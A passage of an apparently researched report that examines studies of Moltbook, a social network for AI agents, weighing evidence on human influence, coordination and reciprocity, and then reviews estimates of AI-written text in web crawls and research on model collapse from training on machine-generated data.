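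Meta agreed to buy the site on 10 March and said its team would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The initial rush of activity had ended by then. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until 6 October and counted 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that. The remaining agents still produced about 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few dozen new agents joined daily.

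### 1.5 million agents, 17,000 people

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents in its first weeks. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts controlled all of these agents, an average of 88 each. An owner could register thousands of agents with a simple script. By October, only 184,909 accounts had ever posted or commented, about 12% of the 1.5 million first claimed.

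The open database also exposed the agents' keys, which their software uses as passwords to post. According to Li, the news site 404 Media found that anyone could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Even after the fix, people can still post as their own agents because they hold the keys. 10a Labs (2026) notes in *When Agents Talk* that Moltbook sets a puzzle before each post to keep humans out, but that a person can solve it by hand or with a language model.

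Even without such intrusions, people shape what the agents write. The owner's files set an agent's beliefs, tone and favourite topics, and the software acts on them, an arrangement 10a Labs calls "delegated agency". An agent that promotes a cryptocurrency because its owner told it to earlier is still a bot, since nobody approves each post. If the owner dictates some of the posts, the account is a hybrid.

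### Reading autonomy from the gaps between posts

Li tried to separate the two from timing alone. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who steps in will do so at odd moments. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours, with a mean gap of four hours. The first leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, which gives a standard deviation of 0.71 hours and a CoV of 0.71 / 4 = 0.18. The second leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which gives a standard deviation of 5.78 hours and a CoV of 1.44. Li would class the first agent as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

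Li applied this to posts from the site's first two weeks and excluded comments, because a mention can prompt an agent to comment at any time.

| CoV | Accounts | Share | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| Above 1.0 | 5,387 | 54.8% | Human-influenced |

These are shares of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The other 46,094 accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too rarely to classify. As a share of all accounts, the 54.8% falls to less than 10%, and the 15.3% to less than 3%.

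### Other reasons for irregular timing

An agent can run without any human intervention and still have irregular gaps. Some simple cases show how easily this happens:

- Skipped turns: an agent wakes exactly on schedule but posts only one time in five, at random. Its CoV is about 0.89, in the unclear range.
- Bursts: an agent wakes every four hours and publishes three posts almost at once. Its CoV is about 1.41.
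- Outages: an agent posts every four hours for ten days, apart from one 44-hour interruption. If the calculation includes the interruption, its CoV is 1.09.

The last two would count as human-influenced. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) instead looked for direct signs of automation and described three agents with "machine signatures" that Lewis thinks rule out a person controlling them, but three cases are too few to generalise from.

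Real agents behave like the second case. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the CoV for the 100 busiest agents still active in March, using posts and comments together. They classed 99 as irregular but reached the opposite conclusion to Li's. Half of the gaps between one agent's 58,995 actions were 0.012 seconds or less, faster than any person could act. Its irregularity came from rapid bursts separated by pauses.

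People can also disturb an agent's timing without writing anything. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook for a week, waking them every 20 minutes. Without interruptions, each agent would have run 504 sessions, but they got about 400 per agent. When a session hit a server problem or a usage limit, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency.

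The method can also fail in the other direction, since an owner could dictate posts and schedule them four hours apart, and Li would class the account as autonomous. Li acknowledges this, and also that there were no posts of known origin to test the classes against. Neither promotional wording nor the owners' Twitter profiles were significantly associated with the timing classes. Li took this to mean that each signal captures a different side of human influence, but one would expect the same result if timing had little to do with human influence.

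### The shutdown as a test

Li's main evidence for the classes therefore comes from the shutdown after the open database was discovered. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's count, and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had come back first, as expected.

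But every agent needed a person to reconnect it, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, not that the owner wrote the posts. The owner of a fully automatic agent might have been watching the site just as closely.

Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, which looks like the opposite result. Li attributes the rise to heartbeat-driven agents that "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people re-engaged. This explanation contradicts the account of the login reset. It also means that Li treats an early return as support for the method whether the accounts are irregular or regular.

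The dates are also doubtful. Li puts the shutdown between 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours. A start on 1 February would fit the 44 hours, but either way the site should have been offline throughout 2 February, when Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) counted 7,899 posts in *Let There Be Claws*. We can't learn much from a test of who came back first if it is unclear when the site was down.

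These problems also affect Li's best-known conclusion, that people were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous, such as claims of consciousness and a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Li looked up the first account to post on each of six such themes and found that none was clearly autonomous. Only four of the six could be classified by timing, three as irregular and one as unclear. Since 15.3% of classified accounts were autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous accounts about half the time. The timing of these four accounts is therefore very little evidence that people started the themes, though they may well have.

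Li's data show that most accounts that posted often did not keep to a fixed schedule. The share of Moltbook's accounts that are hybrids is still unknown, as is the share of its exchanges with no person on either side.

### Four accounts, a third of the comments

Timing is more useful for detecting coordination. Li found that four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of those collected for that part of the analysis. They posted almost all of these on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person's script was running all four accounts, but noted that the comments, which were more varied than usual, could also point to several operators.

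The 32.4% is a share of the comments Li collected, not of all comments on the site. Moltbook counted 3.86 million comments over the two weeks, and the 131,399 that Li collected from the four accounts are 3.4% of that total. The accounts' true share could be higher, because Li may not have collected everything they wrote.

10a Labs found similar bursts among posts. Two spam campaigns published thousands of posts within minutes, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute. Such bursts can dominate any average for the site. They are also a reason not to treat Moltbook's bot-to-bot exchanges as interactions between independent agents, since one person may own both bots.

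### Many comments, little conversation

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied Moltbook's first three and a half days. In that period, 94.6% of posts received a comment, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of all messages, and seven templates, some of them advertising cryptocurrencies, accounted for 16.1%.

Zerhoudi and colleagues covered 40 days and 6.7 million comments, and found that only 40.4% of posts had received any comment by the end of that period. In 85.6% of the threads that had comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. De Marzo and colleagues found a little more structure in longer discussions. Only 13.2% of those with at least 25 comments were completely flat, but the longest reply chain was typically three comments deep, regardless of the number of comments.

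When a post received a comment, the first one arrived after a median of 55 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues attributed this to an "always-on" layer of automated commenters. Ordinary heartbeats could produce about the same median if, for example, 22 agents each woke every 30 minutes, at unrelated times, and always commented on the newest post. A person would have little time to read a post and reply within 55 seconds, but a language model can do both in seconds.

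To test whether comments responded to the posts, Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates and social media to decide whether each comment supported, contradicted or rephrased the post above it. The classifier found none of these links for 64.6% of comments, and it found hardly any contradictions. A joke, a thank-you or a simple question may respond to a post without doing any of the three, so the percentage is hard to interpret without results from the same classifier on ordinary Reddit comments.

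Shared vocabulary provides some support for this. On average, a comment and its post shared 3.2% of their combined words, although another passage in the paper gives 0.69%. Holtz had found an average of 4.1% between pairs of messages from anywhere on the site. The two studies cover different periods and text lengths, but it seems that comments shared no more vocabulary with the posts they answered than messages across the site shared with each other.

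### The comparison with early Reddit

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, August 2026) makes the most direct comparison with people. It compares 17.7 million Moltbook comments, from the site's launch until the end of July, with 3.1 million Reddit comments from a similar period in 2008, when Reddit had just begun to let users create their own communities.

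They drew a link from each commenter to the author of the item they commented on, then counted the patterns these links formed among groups of three accounts. Moltbook had many more cases where an account commented on two others that responded neither to it nor to each other. Reddit had more chains and more pairs who answered each other.

This difference may come partly from how few agents comment. On Moltbook, 45,507 of 183,565 accounts had written a comment, or 25%, compared with 41% on Reddit. Commenters averaged 390 comments each on Moltbook and 62 on Reddit. An account that never comments can't return anyone's comment, so a site with a few very active commenters and many accounts that only post will have mostly one-way links, whether its users are machines or people. The study compares the raw frequency of each pattern, which doesn't separate this effect from a lower tendency to answer.

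Moltbook's communities were also less distinct than Reddit's. The researchers grouped communities that shared many users and measured how similar their posts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Reddit's groups scored 0.609, compared with 0.344 when the researchers shuffled the communities at random. Moltbook's scored 0.426, not far above its shuffled value of 0.347. Moltbook's posts matched their communities' names less well, and the mismatch grew over time.

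Di Ciocco and colleagues caution that the two sites come from different technological periods and that the design of most Moltbook agents is unknown. Reddit was also growing in 2008, while Moltbook was losing users, which may explain some of the differences between them.

### Why reciprocity ranges from 1% to 20%

Published figures for reciprocity on Moltbook are as far apart as 1.0% and 19.7%, although all the studies calculate it with the same formula:

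reciprocity = one-way ties that have a matching tie in the other direction / all one-way ties

Holtz found 70,145 ties between agents and 6,899 pairs of agents with ties in both directions. Each pair contributes two ties, so the reciprocity, or the share of ties that are returned, is 13,798 / 70,145 = 19.7%. The same calculation gives 1.09% for Li, who found 371 such pairs among 68,207 ties, and 3.3% for Zerhoudi and colleagues, who found 18,855 pairs among 1,151,825 ties.

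| Study | Period | What creates a tie | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | Replying to a post or a comment | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | Commenting on a post | 1.0% |
| Li | 14 days | Commenting on a post | 1.09% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | Interacting, with many nested replies missing | 3.3% |

Most of the gap probably comes from the definition of a tie. If agent A publishes a post, B comments on it, and A answers B's comment, Holtz counts a tie in each direction. Li and Price and colleagues count only the tie from B to A, because A's answer is under A's own post. For them, the relationship becomes mutual only if A also comments on a separate post by B, however many replies the two exchange under the first one.

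Holtz's other numbers fit this explanation. About 7% of the 115,031 comments, or some 8,000, were replies to other comments, which is enough to account for nearly all of the 6,899 mutual pairs.

Missing data lowers the figures further. Researchers can count a pair as mutual only if they collect both ties, so a crawl that captures a random half of all ties will roughly halve the measured reciprocity. Li had complete comment threads for only 11.6% of the comments made during the period, and Price and colleagues could retrieve at most 100 comments per post. Zerhoudi and colleagues retrieved only some of the nested replies, which may be why their figure lies between the others.

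Agents have more time to answer each other in 40 days than in three and a half, but more of them also become inactive. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped before the 40 days were over. Holtz's data also end before the flood of 5 February, when accounts that commented on thousands of strangers' posts created ties that hardly anyone would return.

How unusual Moltbook looks depends on the definition of reciprocity. Li described its reciprocity as 23 times lower than that of human networks, which Li put at 20% to 30%. Under Holtz's definition, the site would be close to the bottom of that range. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22% for Twitter, but that figure is the share of follows that users return and doesn't measure replies. A fair comparison requires the same definition for both sites, as in the Reddit study.

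### Looking for the same patterns on mixed sites

If agents talk to each other on X or Reddit as they do on Moltbook, their threads should have quick replies, little nesting and little back-and-forth. These patterns can help researchers decide where to look, but they aren't enough to identify bot-to-bot exchanges.

Many human threads are flat too. Suppose that 5% of the threads on a mixed site are entirely between bots and that 85.6% of these are flat, as on Moltbook. If half of the other threads are also flat, only about 8% of the flat threads are between bots. Labeling every flat thread as a bot thread would therefore produce many errors, and these errors compound when both accounts in an exchange need a label.

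A considered reply within seconds suggests software, but a slow one doesn't rule it out. The Zurich researchers' accounts on r/changemyview waited around 15 minutes to reply. Reciprocity isn't a reliable sign either. On Wikipedia, pairs of bots reverted each other's edits more reciprocally than pairs of people did, while on Moltbook agents seem to answer each other less than people do.

Some patterns don't distinguish agents from people. De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments on a Moltbook post falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as earlier research had found for activity on Twitter. Upvotes differed more, since Moltbook posts with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. But that difference appears only in averages over many posts, so it can't show who wrote a particular post.

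An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until Moltbook made upvoting an explicit step in their checklist. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, the agents' first instruction in every session was to reply to any comments on their posts. Agents with that instruction should return to their own threads much more often than the usual Moltbook agent, and anyone running covert bots on Reddit could give them the same instruction.

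Accounts that repeatedly comment on the same posts within seconds of each other, or publish identical text, probably share an operator or a script. Researchers can search for this coordination on any site with accurate timestamps. The search would miss careful bot farms, so it would give only a minimum number of automated accounts.

Researchers would need error rates to turn any of these patterns into a percentage, and they can't get them from Moltbook while nobody knows which posts people wrote. They could run their own agents on the site, dictate some of the posts and log which ones, but this would only show how often Li's timing classes are right for those agents. For X or Reddit, they would also need a sample of accounts known to belong to people.

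## How much of the crawled web is written with AI

Some online conversation becomes training data for language models, much of it through web crawls, which are automated collections of public web pages. Several teams have recently estimated how much of the text in these collections is AI-written. Their estimates range from 10% to about 50%, mostly because the teams counted different pages.

### How conversation gets into a crawl

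The main public crawl comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. About once a month, its crawler fetches more than 2 billion pages. A Mozilla audit of language models released between 2019 and 2023 found that 64% had used Common Crawl data in some form, according to Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*.

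The crawler misses a lot of social media because it can't log in, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out. Blogs and wikis are easier to reach, and blogspot.com, wikipedia.org and fandom.com were among the most frequent domains in December 2025. The crawl also includes open forums. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an early training dataset, lists the most common 13-word sequences in Common Crawl. One of them, a standard instruction from forum software telling visitors to choose a forum, appeared about 180,000 times.

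Site owners can block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, by adding two lines to a file called robots.txt, according to Common Crawl's website. Dark Visitors' *What Is CCBot?* reports that 22% of the top 1,000 websites do so. Others leave the file unchanged but send the crawler a refusal message, a practice that *Web Crawl Refusals* examined in a snapshot from late 2023. Platforms can also license their data to AI companies, as Reddit has done with Google and OpenAI. Studies of Common Crawl can't measure that text because it never passes through a public crawl.

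### Forum text in open training sets

Companies rarely publish the contents of their training data, so the best figures come from open projects. The dataset behind the first version of OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, had 80 billion tokens from Reddit and about 27 times as many, 2.18 trillion, from Common Crawl, according to *OLMo* (2024). Its successor trained on about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from web data, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). That data had no separate Reddit portion, so any forum text came in with the other web pages.

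The next version used Reddit in another way, as a source for synthetic questions and answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that these made up 5.9% of a 100-billion-token mix used in a later stage of training. The model therefore learned from a machine's version of the comments, even where people had written the originals.

Researchers first have to work out which ordinary crawled pages are forums. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text into 24 formats. It merged comment sections with discussion forums because the language models used for labelling could not confidently distinguish the two. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) provides labels for 23.6 billion pages, including page type, so anyone can count its forum pages. Neither set of labels separates bots' posts from people's.

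### An estimate from 5.1 million pages

The most thorough estimate of AI-written text, published in October 2026, is that 23.6% of pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had generated or edited (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*). The study used 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots, starting in January 2019. It counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which 58% of captured pages had.

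The researchers ranked domains by PageRank, a score based on how many other domains link to a site and how important those domains are. They divided the domains into six tiers because a simple random sample would have included few pages from the web's best-connected sites. From each snapshot they drew about 20,000 domains, including all 900 or so in the top tier, and picked random pages within each domain. They weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the crawl.

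Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars also scored those with English text. The simple correction formula would need a single, known sensitivity and specificity for each detector. The Bayesian model instead treats these rates as unknown and estimates them together with the AI-written share. If θ is the true share for one kind of page, the chance that both detectors flag such a page is

θ × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

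The first part covers AI-written pages that both detectors catch, and the second covers human pages that both flag by mistake. Similar expressions cover the other outcomes. The model looks for values that fit three sets of evidence:

- Pages from 30 snapshots before 2022. Hardly any web text was AI-written then, so nearly every flag was a false alarm. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.
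- Test texts known to be AI-written. Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of the English ones, depending on the collection, but only 36% of those in other languages.
- The flags on newer pages, whose true origin is unknown.

The model produces thousands of plausible combinations of θ and the error rates. Across these, θ has a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4% for August 2026.

Uncertainty about Open Pangram's sensitivity greatly affects the estimated share of AI-written pages. Suppose the detector flags 30% of a group of English pages and has a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. The true share would be 27% if its sensitivity were 1.00, and 41% if it were 0.66.

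### How firm is the 24%?

The old pages are a good check on false alarms because they come from the same crawl as the new ones. Visokay and colleagues also ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, on 20,100 of the old pages. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593, but Pangram 4 flagged two, which strongly suggests that people wrote those pages.

The correction doesn't remove every false positive, though. The corrected estimate of the AI-written share still reaches 4.9% in one tier in 2019, and is about 2% overall in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. One or two percentage points of the 24% may therefore be false positives too.

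Binoculars added little, so the estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. In tests, Binoculars detected 73% of the fully AI-written English texts in one collection, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that Open Pangram flagged. This may be partly because many pages mix human and AI writing, which Binoculars often misses.

The largest uncertainty is how that detector's error rates have changed since 2021. A rise in flags could come from more AI-written pages or from more people writing in a style that sets off the detector. The main model assumes that the error rates shifted only once, after the old snapshots. Alternative versions with that assumption gave 22.3% to 24.2%, apart from one that couldn't represent growth over time and fitted the data very badly. A version with no shift gave 27.7% but also fitted worse. In a small pilot where specificity could change gradually,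 the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%. About a quarter is still the best single estimate, but the published range is too narrow to reflect this uncertainty.

### Growth at the edges of the web

The AI-written share rose by 0.2 percentage points a year before February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from January 2025 until August 2026.

In August 2026 the share was 11.6% in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 27.5% in the least central. The two least central tiers hold 99% of domains and about 70% of eligible pages, and they accounted for 79% of the increase since December 2021. They are mostly the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder.

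Someone who browses by following links would meet less AI-written text than these page counts suggest. The top tier has about 4% of the pages but 30% of the total PageRank, which approximates how often a person clicking links at random would land there. Weighting the tiers by PageRank gives an AI-written share of very roughly 16% to 21%. Neither the page counts nor the weighted share reflects how many people read the pages.

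Language makes about as much difference as centrality. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. The 17.0% figure is less certain because only Open Pangram scored those pages, and it missed most of the AI-written test texts in languages other than English.

### Why Pew found 10%

Two months earlier, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) had reported a much lower figure in Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and ran the same Open Pangram model on them. It flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026.

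The fair comparison is with the 32.8% for English-only pages, which makes the gap wider than the one between the headline figures. The difference in months accounts for less than a percentage point of the gap. Weighting shouldn't explain much either, since both studies estimate a share of pages in the crawl, and Pew's random sample needs no adjustment to do that.

The choice of pages probably explains a large part of the difference. Pew did not require pages to have 500 characters of main text. If 58% of English pages meet that requirement and none of the rest are AI-written, 32.8% of the eligible pages is 19% of all English pages. Including pages that mix English with another language, some of which may be in Pew's sample, lowers this to 16%. Visokay and colleagues calculated that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English-language pages without the 500-character requirement. Pew's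 10% is below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it.

The two studies also ran the detector with different settings. Pew Research Center counted any page scoring at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold chosen to match the results of Pangram's commercial model. Visokay and colleagues used a threshold that flagged 1% of human-written texts in a test collection. Pew gave the detector all of a page's body text, whereas Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and other standard elements that could dilute the signs of AI writing. On pages from before ChatGPT, Pew's procedure flagged about 1%, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the other study. A procedure that flags fewer human-written pages will usually miss more AI-written ones.

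Pew did not correct its 10% estimate for classification errors. If its procedure wrongly flagged 1% of human-written pages and caught between 66% and 100% of AI-written ones, the corrected share would be 9% to 14%. If it caught only half of the AI-written pages, with the same false-alarm rate, the share would be 18%, close to what the other study implies for all English pages. Running both procedures on the same pages would show how much each difference between the studies contributes to the gap in their estimates.

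The two studies agree better on where AI-written text appears. Both found about twice the share on .com sites as on .org sites, and much lower shares on .edu and .gov sites. Bestvater and colleagues also counted features common in chatbots' writing, a method that doesn't require a detector. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in early 2026 as in early 2023. The trend supports the view that AI-written text has become more common, though people may have picked up some of these habits from chatbots.

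### All pages and new pages

Most pages in a crawl are not new, and many are older than ChatGPT. A snapshot covers everything online at one time (a stock), while other studies cover only the pages published in a given period (a flow). The AI-written share is higher in the flow because it contains no old pages.

| Study | Pages counted | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Stock: pages with enough text, August 2026 | 23.6% |
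| Bestvater and colleagues | Stock: English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in the same snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Flow: newly archived English-language sites, by mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | Flow: new English-language articles, early 2026 | 49.9% |

Pew's two figures come from the same snapshot. If 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release and 1% of older pages were flagged, an overall share of 10% would mean that about a quarter of the pages were published after the release. This estimate is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages had a publication date in their code. Dated pages may be more likely to be news or blog posts, which would make the 35% a poor estimate for new pages in general.

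*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive instead of Common Crawl, sampling pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025, with at most one per site. The study ran Pangram's commercial detector on each page's longest paragraph if it had at least 100 words. The flagged share rose from about zero before ChatGPT to roughly 35%. The near-zero early share suggests few false positives, although the study did not correct for detector errors. Sampling one page per site gives a small business as much weight as a large publisher, which probably raises the share. Some pages may also have been online for years before the Internet Archive found them, which would lower it.

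The highest figure is for articles. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers 55,400 English-language articles and list-style posts in Common Crawl published between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors and counted an article as AI-written if AI had written most of it. The share of AI-written articles reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, but has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

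The detectors flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated, and on average missed fewer than 2% of those that Graphite generated with three recent models. Correcting for these errors lowers the latest figure only from 49.9% to 49.6%. But the test articles were entirely AI-generated, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) cautions that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI. The share also varies by type of publisher. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit that found signs of AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025.

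### Can the stock grow faster while the flow is flat?

Graphite's plateau does not contradict a rising stock. If new pages replace a fixed share of old ones each year, then

yearly change in stock = share replaced × (AI-written share of new pages − AI-written share of stock)

If 10% of existing pages and 50% of new pages are written with AI, and a fifth of pages are replaced each year, the overall AI-written share rises by 8 points in the first year. It rises by only 6.4 points in the second, because it is now closer to the share among new pages.

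If the share of new pages written with AI stays flat, the share of all pages written with AI should eventually grow more slowly. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI's share of all English-only pages rose from about 16% in January 2025 to 33% in August 2026. If its share of new pages stayed at 50% throughout, the gap between the two shares halved, and growth should have halved too. Pew's figures for .com sites show no such slowdown, rising from 5.5% in the first half of 2025 to 6.6% in the second half and 9.4% in the first half of 2026.

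One possible explanation is that AI use leveled off in articles but kept growing on other pages, such as product descriptions and company sites. Owners may also be rewriting old pages with chatbots, which would raise the AI share without adding new pages. The measured share would also rise if Open Pangram, the detector used in both the Pew series and the larger study, were wrongly flagging more human-written pages over time.

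### What these figures mean for training data

None of these studies measures bots replying to bots, since an AI-written page can exist without any bot account or reply. Visokay and colleagues say their estimates don't measure AI-written text on social platforms. Their crawl misses most pages behind logins, and their length requirement excludes pages with a single short post. A longer comment thread can qualify, but the whole page gets one score, even if both people and bots wrote it.

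The studies are more informative about the unfiltered web text available for training language models. If a developer collected pages with at least 500 characters of text in August 2026 and filtered no further, roughly a quarter of the pages would be at least partly AI-written. Those pages could hold more than a quarter of the words, because the estimated share was 30.2% among pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% among the shortest pages. Adding older snapshots would lower both the share of pages and the share of words.

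Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI-written pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. They found no significant link between the monthly share of AI-written text and the rate of factual errors, but with only about three years of monthly samples, they could easily have missed a modest one.

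Developers usually filter a crawl before training on it, and a filter can raise or lower the AI-written share. One widely used dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps the 10% of pages that a classifier scores highest. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that the classifier's training examples of good text came from posts in r/ExplainLikeImFive and a collection of chatbot instructions and answers. Wettig and colleagues say that these examples were mostly conversations with GPT-4. Such a filter may favour pages that sound like a chatbot, so a finished training set could contain a larger share of AI-written text than the original crawl.

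## What machine-written text does to models trained on it

A language model trained on a recent web crawl learns partly from text that earlier models wrote. Some of its own output will also end up on the web, where later models will learn from it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the deterioration that can follow "model collapse". At first, a model loses the rare cases in the original data, such as unusual words or uncommon facts. Later, its output varies much less than the original data and hardly resembles it.

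### How errors build up

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error:

- Sampling: a model trains on a limited amount of text, which by chance contains too little of some things and none of others.
- Limits of the model: some models can't represent the data even with an unlimited supply of it. A single bell curve can't fit data with two peaks.
- Limits of training: the training procedure may not find the best version of the model.

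Each generation learns its predecessor's errors along with everything else, and adds its own.

Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words that a model produces, and the next model trains on 1,000 words of that output. The chance that the word is missing from those 1,000 words is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. If each generation trains only on the output of the last, a missing word can't return. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives how long words survive in this simple setting. By its formula, a word that occurs once in the original text has about a 16% chance of lasting ten generations, and a word that occurs ten times has about an 82% chance.

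Variety shrinks in a similar way. Take n numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance σ². Fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable, and draw the next n numbers from the fitted curve. The fitted variance measures the spread around the sample's own average. The sample lies closer to that average than to the true mean, so the variance comes out slightly too small:

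expected variance after k generations = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average. After 100 generations, the mean variance is about 37% of the original (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A few chains that keep a large variance raise this mean, and the median chain keeps about 13%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the variance estimate but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1 as the number of generations goes to infinity. The correction keeps the expected variance at σ², but the median chain loses almost two-thirds of its variance after 100 generations.

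Suresh and colleagues found that the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to n. Large models train on trillions of words, so sampling error alone would take an enormous number of generations to erase common words and phrases. It could erase rare ones much sooner, and the other two kinds of error can do damage within a few generations.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each 64-token passage with another 64 tokens, fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

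When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. These models made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the two setups aren't perfectly comparable. The generated text came from beam search, a method that looks for likely continuations, which probably made each generation's data less varied than ordinary chatbot output.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

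A developer has no reason to throw away human text whenever a new model appears. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with accumulating it, so that each generation trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models produced. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, the error after g generations is

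replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × g

accumulating: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

Here σ² is the noise, d is the number of input variables and T is the number of data points that each generation adds. Under accumulation, the data from generation i make up only 1/i of the total when they are added, so their noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum of these terms stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations there are.

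The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. The middle column covers a variant in which developers discard all earlier data but generate a larger synthetic dataset each time.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The proof assumes that every batch is the same size, that each generation reuses the same inputs, and that the original data stay in the training set forever. Although the error is bounded, the final model's error can be up to 64% higher than the first one's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulation gives a worse final model than training on real data alone.

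In other theoretical work, too, collapse depends on what happens to the old data. In the simple language model studied in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), training on synthetic text alone always leads to collapse. Ott proved in *Context Collapse* (2025) that, for regression and bell curves, collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or remain in use.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. Error on test stories rose when each model's output replaced the training data for the next model, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the existing data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment tested whether models could preserve one body of machine-written text, not the full variety of human writing. In a similar test with pictures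 of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

### New human text

People also keep writing, which none of these calculations includes. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, studied what happens when every generation gets some fresh human text, mixed with output from the latest model. If the share of fresh text is always α and each generation trains on n samples, the error settles at

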